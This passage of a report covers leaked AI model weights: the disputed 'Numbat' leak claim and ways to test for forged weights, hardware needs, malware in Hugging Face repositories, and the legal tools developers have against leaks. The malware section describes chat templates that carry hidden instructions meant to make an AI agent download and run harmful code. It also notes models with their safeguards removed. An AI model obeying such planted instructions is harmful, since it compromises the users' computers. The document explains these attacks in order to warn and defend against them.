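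None of these models needed to be online for long. This table compares when each developer's copy was available with the first known copies elsewhere:

| Model | Developer's copy available | Known outside copy |
|---|---|---|
| WizardLM-2 | A few hours on 15 April 2024 | Users downloaded it during those hours |
| Gemini Nano | In Chrome since 2024 | Users posted extracted files in 2024 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | From 23 July 2024 | Torrent on 22 July |
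| gpt-oss | From 5 August 2025, after a brief early exposure | None known from before the release |
| VibeVoice 7B | About ten days, until 4 September 2025 | Re-upload on 4 September |

The minimum time needed to copy a model depends on the file size and connection speed. WizardLM-2's largest version has 141 billion weights, or 282 GB at 16 bits. At 14 MB per second, the download takes 5.6 hours, so a home user with that connection could easily have failed to finish before the model was withdrawn. A full gigabit connection (125 MB per second) would cut the time to 38 minutes.

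On the same fast connection, Llama 3.1 405B takes almost two hours to download and Gemini Nano takes 14 seconds. A company that notices its mistake within half an hour may still be able to stop anyone from getting all of a very large model, but it would almost certainly be too late for a model small enough to run in a browser.

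## Numbat: the disputed leak claim of November 2026

By 1 November 2026, an account called burner22 had opened a Hugging Face repository that supposedly held an unreleased Anthropic checkpoint with about 14 trillion parameters, far larger than any of these models. The files totaled 7.72 TB, more than nine times the size of the Llama 3.1 405B torrent, and would take 17 hours to download even on a gigabit connection.

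burner22, in *numbat*, described the model as a checkpoint from the next training run in the class of Mythos, Anthropic's flagship line. The card listed 772 files of weights in safetensors, a format that stores tables of numbers and a short header describing them. It also listed Python code for running the model, a tokenizer with 131,072 tokens, and text files that burner22 presented as evaluation results and the end of a training log. Asked in the card's own list of questions how they got the files, burner22 declined to explain. The answer to "Is this real?" was "Yes."

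Doubters pointed out that Hugging Face's page displayed a size of 6.8 trillion parameters, about half of what the card claimed. Some also said that the values in the files matched random numbers. Anthropic does not appear to have commented, and there is no public record of a takedown notice or of anyone getting the model to write a sentence.

### The case for a leak

The codename is probably genuine. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reported that in March 2026 Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code, by including an internal debugging file in an update. burner22 quoted a comment in that code about removing a section "when we launch numbat". But the code had already been public for seven months, so anyone could have taken the name from it.

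burner22 also argued that the architecture was what people would expect of such a model. It combines two published methods for using earlier tokens: multi-head latent attention, which keeps a compressed record of each one, and Gated DeltaNet, which keeps a running summary of fixed size. Each mixture-of-experts layer has 1,224 experts to choose from. The router picks 48 of them for each token, and one more is always active. Anthropic doesn't publish its architectures, so outsiders have nothing to compare this with, and a hoaxer would also choose a design that people expected.

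The size is believable too. Huxiu's *8万亿，梁文锋也开始卷“超大”* (2026) repeats an industry estimate, first reported by the Financial Times, that Mythos 5 has about 8 trillion parameters. It adds that ByteDance was training a model that might reach 10 trillion.

burner22 said that Anthropic's evaluation team compresses each checkpoint to NVFP4, a 4-bit format, to run tests on about 85 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. That many chips would have enough memory, at 96 GB each and 8.16 TB in total, but the format fits them less well. NVFP4 is Nvidia's format, designed for Nvidia's processors, and the narrowest format that Trainium2 calculates with directly has 8 bits. Anthropic could have written software to unpack the weights as needed, though NVFP4 would be an odd choice for that.

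### Where the 6.8 trillion comes from

NVFP4 gives each weight 4 bits and adds an 8-bit scale for every 16 weights. Sixteen weights therefore take 64 + 8 = 72 bits, or 9 bytes. The card gives the exact total as 7,720,300,817,720 bytes:

7,720,300,817,720 ÷ 9 × 16 ≈ 13.7 trillion weights

That agrees with "about 14 trillion". The displayed figure is lower because common file formats have no convenient way to store half a byte, so programs pack two 4-bit weights into each byte. A site that counts bytes then counts each pair of weights as one. The model card for *deepseek v4 tiny random bf16* warns that counts of packed elements "are not model parameter counts".

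Hugging Face has shown low parameter counts for compressed models before. It lists TheBloke's *Falcon-180B-Chat-AWQ*, a 4-bit copy of a model with 180 billion parameters, at 25.7 billion. The copy stores its weights in 32-bit numbers, each of which can hold eight, so 180 billion weights would fill 22.5 billion numbers. The scales and uncompressed tables probably account for the other 3.2 billion.

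For Numbat, packing two weights per byte gives 6.86 trillion bytes of weights, close to the displayed figure, though it would round to 6.9. The scales take up another 0.86 trillion bytes. If the site counted them as well, as it seems to have done for Falcon, a complete file in pure NVFP4 would show 7.7 trillion. Something else has to explain the gap:

| Possible explanation for 6.8 trillion | What it requires | Weights in the full model |
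|---|---|---:|
| The site ignored the scales | About 80 billion weights stored at 16 bits | 13.5 trillion |
| The site counted the scales, and much of the model is uncompressed | About 920 billion weights stored at 16 bits | 11.4 trillion |
| The site counted the scales before the upload had finished | About 680 of the 772 files online | 13.7 trillion |

The middle explanation contradicts the card's figure of 14 trillion. The last one would fit burner22's remark that the files were "all uploading", but it assumes that Hugging Face counts an incomplete set of files. Someone could settle the matter without downloading the model by reading the header at the start of each safetensors file, which lists the file's tables, their dimensions and their number format.

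Packing thus explains most of the discrepancy, so the objection is only weak evidence that Numbat is a fake. The displayed size does not support burner22's claim either, because a file of random numbers with the same headers would display the same size.

### Valid files with nothing in them

Some hobbyists had already shown that a model's displayed size is weak evidence of what it contains. tsfrm's *vacuum-16t*, a joke model that was online by late July 2026, has 16.5 trillion parameters, all zero. Its maker explains that Hugging Face calculates the parameter count from the dimensions in the file headers and never reads the weights. The site also stores identical blocks of data only once, so uploading 8.25 TB of zeros took about 692 KB of traffic. *leviathan-19t* followed with 19 trillion zeros, and Solenopsisbot's *NullNet Mini* with 1.2 quadrillion across 10,000 files.

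All of these have headers that match their contents and sizes that add up, and a program can open them without an error. burner22 offered the same kind of evidence for Numbat: file sizes, table counts and index entries that agree across all 772 files. A short script can make these agree no matter what numbers it fills the files with.

burner22's more technical evidence is no better. The card reports that the 4-bit values decode correctly with their scales and that blocks "round-trip", which means that decoding them and encoding them again gives back the same bits. In NVFP4 the sixteen possible codes stand for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and for the same values with a minus sign. Every code is valid. If someone fills a block with coin tosses and gives it an ordinary scale, each code decodes to one of those values times the scale, and encoding that result with the same scale brings back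 the original code. A trained model passes this test, but so does noise.

The supplied Python code has a slot for every table in the files, which shows that one person or program prepared both. People also publish untrained models that load correctly. *Llama-3.2-1B-random-weights* (cdomingoenrich, 2026), for example, has the design of a Llama model and the weights such a model would have before training. Researchers use untrained models to test software or to study how training begins.

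Random numbers require more data to be sent than zeros, because their blocks aren't identical. A forger would have to send all 7.72 TB or repeat one random block many times. Repetition would be easy to catch, since trained weights don't contain long repeated sequences. Hugging Face could check its own records for how much distinct data the repository contains.

### Looking for a random seed

The claim that Numbat's values "match random numbers" is weak evidence that the weights are fake if it means only that a chart of the values looks like a bell curve, because the weights of trained models often look like that too. But if it means someone reproduced the exact values in the exact order, the weights are fake.

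A tester can reproduce the numbers exactly because ordinary software doesn't produce truly random ones. It calculates a long sequence from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. A tester can guess that the forger used a popular library and a seed such as 0 or 42, generate the numbers, compress them to NVFP4, and compare them with the file.

A match is extremely unlikely to be a coincidence. If two unrelated 4-bit weights agree one time in five, the chance that 100 in a row agree is 0.2¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁷⁰. Even a tester who tried all 4.3 billion seeds that fit in 32 bits would have a negligible chance of a false match. Genuine weights also begin as random numbers, but they would no longer reproduce the sequence after the 1.8 million training steps that burner22 claimed.

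Failure to find a seed is very weak evidence against forgery. The forger may have used another library, filled the tables in a different order, or taken numbers from a source with no guessable seed. No public write-up appears to give a seed for Numbat and the weights it reproduces, so the accusation remains unproven, though anyone who has such a seed could settle the dispute by posting one line of code.

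### Patterns in the tables

Training leaves patterns that a tester can find without knowing how a forger made the numbers. One way to look for them is to calculate a table's largest singular value, which is the most that the table can lengthen any list of numbers it multiplies. If a table has m rows and n columns of independent random numbers with standard deviation σ, its largest singular value is close to:

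σ × (√m + √n)

For a 4,096 by 4,096 table of random numbers with σ = 0.02, the limit on singular values is 2.56. Adding a faint regular pattern that raises or lowers each weight by 0.005, depending on its row and column, increases the standard deviation only from 0.0200 to 0.0206, and a chart of the weights would look the same. But the pattern has a singular value of 0.005 × 4,096, or about 20.5, which is eight times the limit for random numbers and too large a difference for rounding to 4 bits to hide.

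Training adds many such patterns, because a layer learns to respond strongly to some combinations of inputs and ignore others. If hundreds of Numbat's large tables all stayed at the random limit, it would be very hard to believe that anyone had trained the model.

An even simpler test is to check the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers. In a model trained on a lot of English, related tokens, such as "Monday" and "Tuesday", have similar lists. The usual measure of similarity is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and averages 0 for random ones. With 10,000 numbers per token, random lists rarely score more than 0.03 from zero, so a similarity of 0.3 for dozens of related pairs would clearly not be due to chance. With 131,072 tokens, the table would take up about 2.6 GB at 16 bits per number, and a tester could download it without the rest of the model.

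*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much trained weights can reveal. The researchers showed GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, the 17,253 weights of a small game-playing network and asked which game the network had learned. Working without tools, Astra answered Breakout with 99% confidence. The researchers also had Astra find a fault in the weights of a small Qwen language model. Changing 0.016% of those weights raised the Qwen model's score on a maths test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Numbat is many thousands of times larger than either network, but a tester would need only a sample of its tables to tell whether they contained learned structure.

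A careful forger could defeat these tests by filling the files with pieces of a real open-weight model, which would have all the patterns of trained weights. Testers could then use provenance tests to look for the source among published models, but they couldn't use them to link Numbat to Anthropic because they don't have Anthropic's weights.

### What running it would settle

The most direct test is whether the model can predict text. An untrained model spreads its probability almost evenly over the vocabulary, which for Numbat would mean a perplexity of about 131,072. A good language model usually scores below 10 on ordinary prose. burner22 said the checkpoint was from step 1,830,000 of about 1.96 million, or 93% of the way through training, so it should already write fluently. Its loss, the measure of prediction error used in training, should also be close to any loss figures in the log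 that burner22 supplied.

This test needs less hardware than the file's size suggests. To score a passage, a program can load one layer at a time and send all the passage's tokens through it before loading the next. It reads the whole file once and holds only a small part of it in memory at a time. Reading 7.72 TB from a fast solid-state disk at 7 GB per second takes about 18 minutes. Once the download had finished, a hobbyist with an 8 TB disk and a good graphics card could score a thousand tokens in an evening.

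Nonsense output would not quite prove that the model is fake, because a mistake in the code can make a genuine model produce nonsense. The people who converted Miqu had to restore the order of some rows to avoid this. With Numbat, though, the uploader also supplied the code and claimed that it worked.

Comparing the model's answers with those from the developer's service helped with Miqu but would be of little use here. Anthropic had not released Numbat, so there was no hosted copy to test. Anthropic's released models have had further training to follow instructions, while burner22 described Numbat as a raw checkpoint without that training. Even a close resemblance to the released models might come from distillation.

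Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models*, published on 2 November 2026, calls judging a model's identity from its output alone "unreliable". It presents FlashProve, a system that lets a company commit to a particular model and then prove cryptographically that this model produced a given answer. Such a proof protects customers of a hosted model, but someone who has a file of model weights can't use it to prove where the file came from unless the developer cooperates.

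On the available evidence, Numbat is more likely a hoax than a leak. Someone with a working checkpoint could have posted a perplexity score or a page of its writing for others to try to reproduce. burner22 offered only a public codename, a plausible design and checks that random numbers would pass. The 5,846 downloads recorded by 1 November don't show that anyone examined the files closely and found the claim credible. Complete copies would have totalled 45,000 TB, so nearly all the downloads must have been requests for a few small files.

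### Hardware for a leaked frontier model

If a file like this were genuine, its size would decide who could use it. This table compares the claimed size of Numbat with other large models, all at NVFP4's 4.5 bits per weight. The last column counts 80 GB H100 processors and leaves no room for the conversation:

| Model | Total weights | Used for each token | Size at 4.5 bits | H100s to hold it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
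| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 52 billion | 0.56 TB | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 0.90 TB | 12 |
| Qwen3.8 | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 1.35 TB | 17 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | Not listed | 1.58 TB | 20 |
| Mythos 5 (estimate) | 8 trillion | Unknown | 4.5 TB | 57 |
| Numbat (claimed) | 13.7 trillion | About 550 billion | 7.72 TB | 97 |

The sizes of DeepSeek V4-Pro, Kimi K3 and Mythos 5 come from Huxiu, and those of Qwen3.8 from Qwen's page. The figure of 550 billion for Numbat is based on the assumption that almost all its weights belong to experts. Numbat uses 49 of its 1,225 experts, or 4%, at a time.

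Numbat would fill the memory of thirteen servers with eight H100s each, or of 322 gaming cards with 24 GB each. Even if it were compressed further to 3 bits per weight, the level of the smallest Miqu file, it would take up 5.1 TB and still be too large to run on a home computer.

Software is a smaller obstacle. Unsloth's *Mistral-Large-4-1T-A52B-GGUF* packages a trillion-parameter model for llama.cpp, and a user can start it with one command. Programmers would have to add support for a new architecture, but if a leak included working code, as burner22's supposedly did, they could use it as a reference.

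A patient hobbyist could even run Numbat from a disk, because llama.cpp can read weights from there as it needs them. Generating text is far slower than scoring it, because the program must finish each token before starting the next. Each new token would require reading up to 4% of the file, or 309 GB, which takes 44 seconds at 7 GB per second. At that rate, a 300-token answer would take almost four hours. That is enough to satisfy someone's curiosity but too slow for programming or for an automated agent that generates thousands of tokens per task.

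Companies avoid this delay by spreading the model over many chips and keeping every weight in fast memory. *How Cerebras runs a 3T-parameter model on 44 GB chips* (Owen, 2026) summarises how the chipmaker Cerebras does this with Kimi K3. Each chip holds part of the model, and only intermediate results travel between chips. Every conversation also needs memory on many of the chips, which limits how many people can use the model at once. Numbat's weights alone would fill 176 of these 44 GB chips.

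A leaked frontier model would therefore be most useful to organisations that already had a data centre, such as rival developers, cloud companies and governments. Hobbyists could pool their money to rent servers for a few days, but they would have to find a company willing to run a stolen model. The most practical way to use that time might be to distil the model into a smaller one that people could run at home. A raw checkpoint would be poorly suited to this because it doesn't reliably answer questions.

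Fine-tuning Numbat would be harder than fine-tuning Miqu was. QLoRA, the method used to make Senku, still has to load the entire model, and its usual compression to 4 bits would save no memory because Numbat's weights were already 4-bit.

### The risk to people who download

A repository can harm the people who try it, whether or not the weights are real. On 7 May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found malicious code in the repository Open-OSS/privacy-filter, which imitated an OpenAI release and copied its model card almost word for word. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours.

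Those numbers probably came mostly from automated accounts. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names in one of two patterns, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. The number of victims is unknown and was presumably far below 244,000, but the inflated figures put the repository where real users would see it.

The harm came from a script that the card told users to run, not from the weights. On Windows, the script installed a program that stole saved passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run it to wipe the computer and replace every password stored there. Hugging Face removed the repository, and the company also identified six others from another account with nearly the same code, some named after popular models.

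The second case involved the model files themselves. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan found five with malicious GGUF files, which together had 2,428 downloads. Düzgün notes that this figure counts downloads, not people, despite the word "victims" in the title.

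Two of the five files had a Windows trojan hidden after the end of the weights, in a part of the file that the programs that run models never read. The other three used the chat template, a small piece of code that formats each conversation for the model, to add hidden instructions meant to make an AI agent download and run something harmful. All five could infect a computer only if a person or an agent ran a command; opening the model was not enough.

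Five in 3.27 million is about one repository in 650,000, which is reassuring for anyone who uses well-known models. But the figure covers only harmful GGUF files, so it leaves out repositories like the fake privacy filter. People looking for leaks and unrestricted models also run a higher risk than average, since the attackers advertised most of these files as "uncensored" versions.

Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026). But one of the files was still available from Ollama, another service for downloading models, where it had 173 downloads. Ollama's hash for the file matched the one in Düzgün's analysis, so KIberblick could identify the file without downloading it.

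Safetensors is safer than GGUF in one respect. Its loader rejects any file whose declared tables don't fill the space exactly, so an attacker can't add a program at the end. It is also much safer than the older PyTorch format, which can contain instructions that run as soon as someone opens the file. An attacker could still hide data in the weights themselves, but another program would have to extract and run it.

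The safetensors format protects users only from malicious code in the weight files. Düzgün notes that safetensors models have chat templates too, in a separate file. A repository can also include Python code for an unusual architecture, and Hugging Face's software will run that code if the user turns on the trust_remote_code setting. In November 2026 attackers used this setting to run malicious code before the software read any weights, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026).

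Victims of the fake privacy filter could have looked for the genuine version on OpenAI's own page. People who download a supposed leak can't make that check because an unreleased model has no official page, and they expect a leaker to use an anonymous account. The Numbat card lists the same trust_remote_code setting as one way to load the model. Nothing indicates that burner22's code is malicious, but testers can find out whether the weights are random without running it, because the headers, the seed test and the statistics require only the safetensors files and a few lines of their own code.

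## What a developer can do about a leak

A developer that finds its weights on a public website usually starts with a takedown notice, as Anlatan, Stability AI and Meta did. In the United States, the procedure comes from section 512 of the copyright statute, which the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) added in 1998. If a site promptly removes infringing material when the copyright owner complains, the owner can't claim damages from the site for what its users uploaded. A site can ignore the notice, but it then loses this protection.

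### Notice and counter-notice

Under the takedown process described in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17*, the owner or its agent sends the site a signed notice that identifies the work and locates the copy. The sender must state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised and swear under penalty of perjury to having authority to act for the owner. The site then removes the material and tells the uploader. Under GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy*, if only part of a repository infringes, the user gets about one business day to fix it before GitHub disables the whole repository.

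An uploader who thinks the removal was a mistake can send a counter-notice, also under penalty of perjury. The site must restore the material after 10 to 14 business days, unless the owner reports that it has sued the uploader.

A counter-notice must include the uploader's name, address and telephone number, and the uploader must accept the jurisdiction of a US federal court. Shawn Presser had already spoken to the press under his own name, so he had little anonymity to lose by filing one. Whoever ran the miqudev account would have had to reveal their identity. The owner can also ask a federal court to subpoena the site for an uploader's identity, although the records of a throwaway account may not reveal it.

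The sender of a takedown notice doesn't have to register the work or prove that copyright protects it. A developer can therefore get a page removed even if a court would find no copyright in the weights. Senders who knowingly make a false claim are liable for the damage it causes, but a developer can honestly believe a claim that courts haven't settled.

The weakness of the developer's copyright claim starts to matter once someone files a counter-notice. The owner of a US work has to register it before suing, so the developer must quickly decide whether to defend a doubtful copyright in court or let the material return, as Meta did with Presser's script.

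DMCA takedown notices don't work well against torrents. Under Section 512, notices apply to services that keep temporary copies, store users' files, or link to material, but not to services that only carry traffic. Torrent users keep the files on their own disks, and their internet providers only carry the pieces between them, so there is no host to notify. The developer can ask a forum or search engine to remove a magnet link, but the link is just a line of text that anyone can post somewhere else.

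The developer could also sue the people sharing the torrent, though winning a case would remove only one copy. Their network addresses are visible to everyone else in the torrent, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2003 that copyright owners can't use a DMCA subpoena to get names from a company that only carries traffic. The owner usually has to sue an unnamed defendant first and then ask the court to make the internet provider identify the customer.

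### The Claude Code takedowns

Notices can also remove too much, as happened after the source code of Claude Code leaked on 31 March 2026. The leaked package did not include the model's weights. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that human error in packaging the release caused the leak and that no sensitive customer data had leaked.

That night GitHub received a notice against a copy posted by the user nirholas. According to Ars Technica, the notice listed nearly 100 forks, but GitHub disabled about 8,100 repositories because the sender had alleged that all or most of the forks infringed in the same way. In 2023, Meta's contractor had made the same allegation about the forks of Presser's repository.

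This time, many of the forks GitHub disabled were copies of material that Anthropic had published on purpose. According to TechDefused, Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, explained that the repository in the notice belonged to a network connected to Anthropic's own public repository. One of the forks belonged to a developer known as Theo, who had only edited a "skill", a set of instructions for the tool. PiunikaWeb (2026) quotes the newsletter writer Gergely Orosz, who called the takedown neither acceptable nor legal. It was careless, but the DMCA penalises only knowing misrepresentation. Anthropic soon cut the notice back to one repository and 96 forks.

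The notice also couldn't stop people from rewriting the program. A project called Claw-Code did this and said that independent audits had found none of Anthropic's code in it. *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*, a legal commentary, doubts that US law clearly protects the project. (There was one notice, not thousands.) The law firm Bean Kinney describes a safer method, the clean room, in which the new version is written by programmers who have never seen the original. In a 1992 case, a company locked away the code an employee had copied and had other people rewrite the program without that employee. The court found that the new version didn't infringe copyright. Programmers or AI agents that consult the leaked code as they work are not using a clean room.

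Anthropic had a stronger copyright claim than a developer whose weights leak, because copyright clearly protects code that people write, and nobody writes the individual numbers in a model. The authorship of some programs may also be open to dispute, since AI now writes much of the code at the leading developers.

### Does copyright protect weights?

In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), Princeton computer scientist Henderson and Stanford law professor Lemley conclude that copyright usually doesn't protect model weights. Their main argument is about human authorship. The US Copyright Office requires a person to have "actually formed" the creative elements of a work, and compares prompting an AI model to giving instructions to a commissioned artist. Henderson and Lemley think the comparison also fits training, since engineers choose the data and the method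 but an algorithm sets the weights.

The best reply is that the engineers might count as authors because they control the training. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?*, which discusses European law, mentions this argument but treats it as debatable. An experiment by the Stanford researchers who tested Miqu's ancestry counts against it. They trained two models identically except for random differences, and the models showed no sign of being related. The human choices were the same for both, so they can't explain why the two files contain different numbers.

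A developer could also point to object code, the ones and zeros that software produces from a programmer's text. People can't easily read object code, but an appeals court ruled in 1983 that copying it can infringe copyright. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is a translation of something a person wrote, which weights are not.

US copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, however they are expressed. This exclusion may cover weights, since they exist to make a calculation work and changing them changes the result. In most of the cases that established this limit for software, the defendants had copied only functional parts of a program, while someone who downloads a leak copies the whole file. This difference might help a developer, but only if the file contains some protected expression.

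Copyright can protect a collection of facts if someone chose or arranged them creatively, so a developer might also claim that its weights are a protected compilation of its training data. Henderson and Lemley doubt that automatically filtering huge amounts of web text is creative enough. Even if it were, the copyright would cover the selection of texts, which a table of weights doesn't resemble.

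A developer could instead train a model to memorise text that the developer owns, then claim that every copy of the weights contains that text. AI companies have a good reason not to argue this in court, since some of the writers and artists suing them say that the models contain copies of their work. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) counts more than a hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI and copyright. In November 2025 an English court held that Stability AI's model was not an infringing copy of Getty's images, while a German court ruled the other way on song lyrics that OpenAI's models had memorised. These rulings concern other people's rights in the training data, so they don't decide whether a developer owns its weights.

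As of November 2026, no US court appears to have decided whether copyright protects model weights. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide by the law firm Sidley Austin, reported in September that no US decision had squarely established such protection and considered it unlikely. The closest ruling is *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, in which an appeals court held that copyright requires a human author. The Supreme Court declined to review it, according to NYSBA's *Assessing Human Authorship in AI-Generated Works*. But Stephen Thaler had listed a machine as the sole author of a picture, while a developer would presumably name its engineers as the authors of the weights.

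On the arguments so far, a developer that sued for copyright infringement over leaked weights would probably lose. It may have copyright in the code that runs the model, but hobbyists don't need that code, and they ran LLaMA with llama.cpp instead.

Mistral has another possible claim because it is based in the European Union. EU law gives database makers a separate 15-year right if they invested substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents. The right covers copying or reusing a substantial part, so it might also cover merges and fine-tunes. But the EU's top court has ruled that money spent creating data doesn't count, only money spent finding and collecting data that already existed. Wolters Kluwer's article treats weights as a reorganised form of the training data, which would avoid this problem. That seems strained, since training produces new numbers. American developers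 couldn't use the right because it is only for makers based in the EU.

### Trade secrets

Trade-secret law suits weights better because it doesn't require an author. The United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021) defines a trade secret as information that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret and that has economic value because others don't know it and can't readily discover it by proper means. A closed model on a well-guarded server meets both conditions.

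The developer has a good claim against an employee or customer who promised confidentiality and then posted the file. Stealing a trade secret can also be a federal crime if the thief knew that the theft would hurt the owner and benefit someone else, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024). A fan who shares an old prototype might persuade a jury that they expected no harm to the owner.

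Some developers in these cases would struggle to show that they took reasonable measures. Mensch wrote that Mistral had distributed Miqu "quite openly", which a defence lawyer could quote. The Innovation Attorney's *The Claude Source Code Leak* argues that Anthropic probably lost protection for Claude Code by publishing the code itself, even though it did so by accident. Google would also have difficulty with Gemini Nano, because it put the file in an ordinary folder on users' computers and the statute does not treat reverse engineering as improper. The law firm Venable's *When Proprietary Code Escapes* (2026) advises companies to limit access to people who need it and to identify each secret before anything leaks, because courts expect a company to specify what it is protecting.

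The law also makes a person liable for acquiring or passing on a secret if they knew, or had reason to know, that someone else had obtained it improperly. A person who downloads a torrent labelled as a leak plainly has reason to know. But this liability applies only while the information is still secret.

The California Court of Appeal's *DVD Copy Control Association Inc. v. Andrew Bunner* (2004) shows how quickly that can change. Film companies scrambled their DVDs with a system called CSS, and player manufacturers had to keep its details confidential. On 6 October 1999, DeCSS, a program that could unscramble the discs, appeared online. In November the industry's lawyers sent 66 letters to website operators and hosts, but only about 25 sites came down. By the time the association sued on 27 December, 82 days after the first posting, it had found DeCSS or links to it on at least 118 web pages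 in 11 countries. Angry programmers then handed out disks at the courthouse and printed parts of the code on T-shirts.

A trial judge banned the defendants from posting the program, reasoning that otherwise thieves could destroy any secret by publishing it widely. The appeals court reversed the order against Andrew Bunner, one of the people who had reposted it. The court found that nobody had shown the information was still secret when he posted it, and that a ban on disclosure could no longer protect it. The judges also rejected the idea that everyone who knew of the program's dubious origin was liable for repeating it, since publicity about the case would then make almost anyone liable.

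The judges accepted that the person who first steals a secret can still owe damages after everyone else has become free to copy it. They also acknowledged that an anonymous or penniless defendant could destroy a valuable secret and leave "no one to hold liable".

Bunner's case concerned a preliminary order under one state's law, so other courts need not follow it. If they did, most people who downloaded LLaMA or Miqu after the first few days would be hard to pursue. A developer that acts within hours has a better chance, because the court said that an obscure or brief posting doesn't necessarily end secrecy. A large file also gives a developer more time to act. If Hugging Face had removed a genuine 7.72 TB checkpoint before anyone could finish downloading it, the weights might still count as secret. The full-precision version of Miqu may even still be Mistral's secret, since nobody has published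 it.

Free speech is another obstacle to stopping republication. EFF's *Misappropriation Of Trade Secrets* describes a 1999 case in which Ford asked a court to stop a website owner from publishing its confidential documents. The court refused because the First Amendment generally bars the government from blocking speech in advance. The California Supreme Court was later more favourable to companies in Bunner's case, holding that such an order would be constitutional if trade-secret law properly supported it. The lower court then decided that trade-secret law didn't support the order.

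### Whom a licence binds

If copyright protects a file, nobody may copy it without permission, and the owner can attach conditions to that permission. Those conditions apply whether or not the person copying the file has read them. Without copyright, a licence can work only as a contract, which binds the people who agreed to it.

The researchers who applied for LLaMA had accepted Meta's terms, but people who found the torrent on 4chan had not. Henderson and Lemley note that people regularly re-upload models with the licence changed or missing, so later users may never see the original terms. Mistral's newer research licence is written to apply "regardless of the source" of a copy, but that wording can't create an agreement with someone who never accepted it. 152334H's ban on merging the 16-bit copy of Miqu had the same weakness.

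A contract may fail even against someone who signed it. Federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that amount to copyright under another name, and US appeals courts disagree about when a contract claim fits that description. In 1996 the appeals court in Chicago held that an ordinary contract claim doesn't, because a contract binds only those who agree to it. In 2022 the appeals court in New York rejected a claim by Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, that Google had breached its terms by copying its transcriptions. Genius didn't own the lyrics, and the judges found that it was trying to control copying through a contract. A developer without copyright in its weights would be in a similar position if its licence only forbade copying. According to Henderson and Lemley, copyright law is less likely to override a contract that includes a promise to pay.

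As of late 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce its rules on responsible use. They also reported that Meta had given up sending notices about LLaMA as copies multiplied and people contested the notices.

### How Hugging Face decides

A host can remove a file under its own rules even if the law doesn't require it. A clause in Hugging Face's content policy lets the company moderate or remove models case by case but doesn't define the criteria, according to *Hugging Face Content Policy*, ConductAtlas' annotated archive of the terms. For copyright complaints, Hugging Face follows the DMCA procedure and gives the complainant 14 business days after a counter-notice to take legal action.

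In the cases here, Hugging Face seems to have acted when a developer complained. It removed LLaMA and SDXL 0.9 on request, but left Miqu up when Mistral only asked for credit. US law doesn't require hosts to search for infringing files, but they must remove files that obviously infringe. If copyright protects model weights, a page that describes its contents as the leaked NovelAI model, as deepghs's did, looks like an obvious case. Hugging Face can't settle whether copyright does protect them.

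Hugging Face enforces its other rules unevenly. Its policy forbids content designed to break into systems or generate malicious code. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July the site hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as having had their safeguards removed. In early October, Hugging Face took down a version of the open-weight model GLM-5.3 that its maker had advertised for offensive cyberattacks. Another version by the same person remained available to users who accepted its conditions, and so did a different GLM-5.3 derivative whose makers said they had tested it by generating ransomware. Hugging Face didn't answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed only one. A developer therefore can't count on the site's safety rules to get a leaked model removed, even if people are using it to do harm.

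In September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face. The Stochastic Parrot's *What NVIDIA Is Buying* (2026), an article by a machine-run news site, gives the price as $12.93 billion and the expected closing date as the first half of 2027, if regulators approve. Nvidia promised that Hugging Face would keep supporting open models from every developer. By November there was no public sign that the deal had changed how Hugging Face handles leaks. Nvidia has commercial reasons both to act against leaks and to tolerate them, because it sells chips to many of the companies whose models might leak and also to people who run open models at home.

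### Pirate Face

Some hobbyists worry about depending on one company for their models. Pirate Face, which was online in 2026, makes torrents of models from Hugging Face and publishes their magnet links. Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* counts more than 669,000 eligible models. While a model is still on Hugging Face, people using the torrent can also download it from there, but if Hugging Face removes it, they have to get it from one another. Each file comes with the SHA-256 hash that Hugging Face recorded, so users can check that nobody has altered it.

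The site claims its links "can never be taken down", but its own figures suggest they are more fragile. The 765 GB torrent of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had one participant with a complete copy, and Qwen3.8 27B had seven. If Hugging Face deleted the DeepSeek model and that participant went offline, the magnet link would stop working. One picture on the site shows 1,240 people sharing a model after its removal, but this appears to be a mock-up. Another picture shows a hash, supposedly of a 6.7 GB file, that is actually the hash of the word "test".

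Pirate Face concentrates on models under the permissive Apache 2.0 and MIT licences, not on leaks, and a model must already be on Hugging Face before anyone can submit it. But uploaders choose the licence labels, and 152334H's copy of Miqu originally had an MIT label. A leak with such a label might get into the index before its developer complained. The planned option to publish directly on Pirate Face would remove the need to use Hugging Face.

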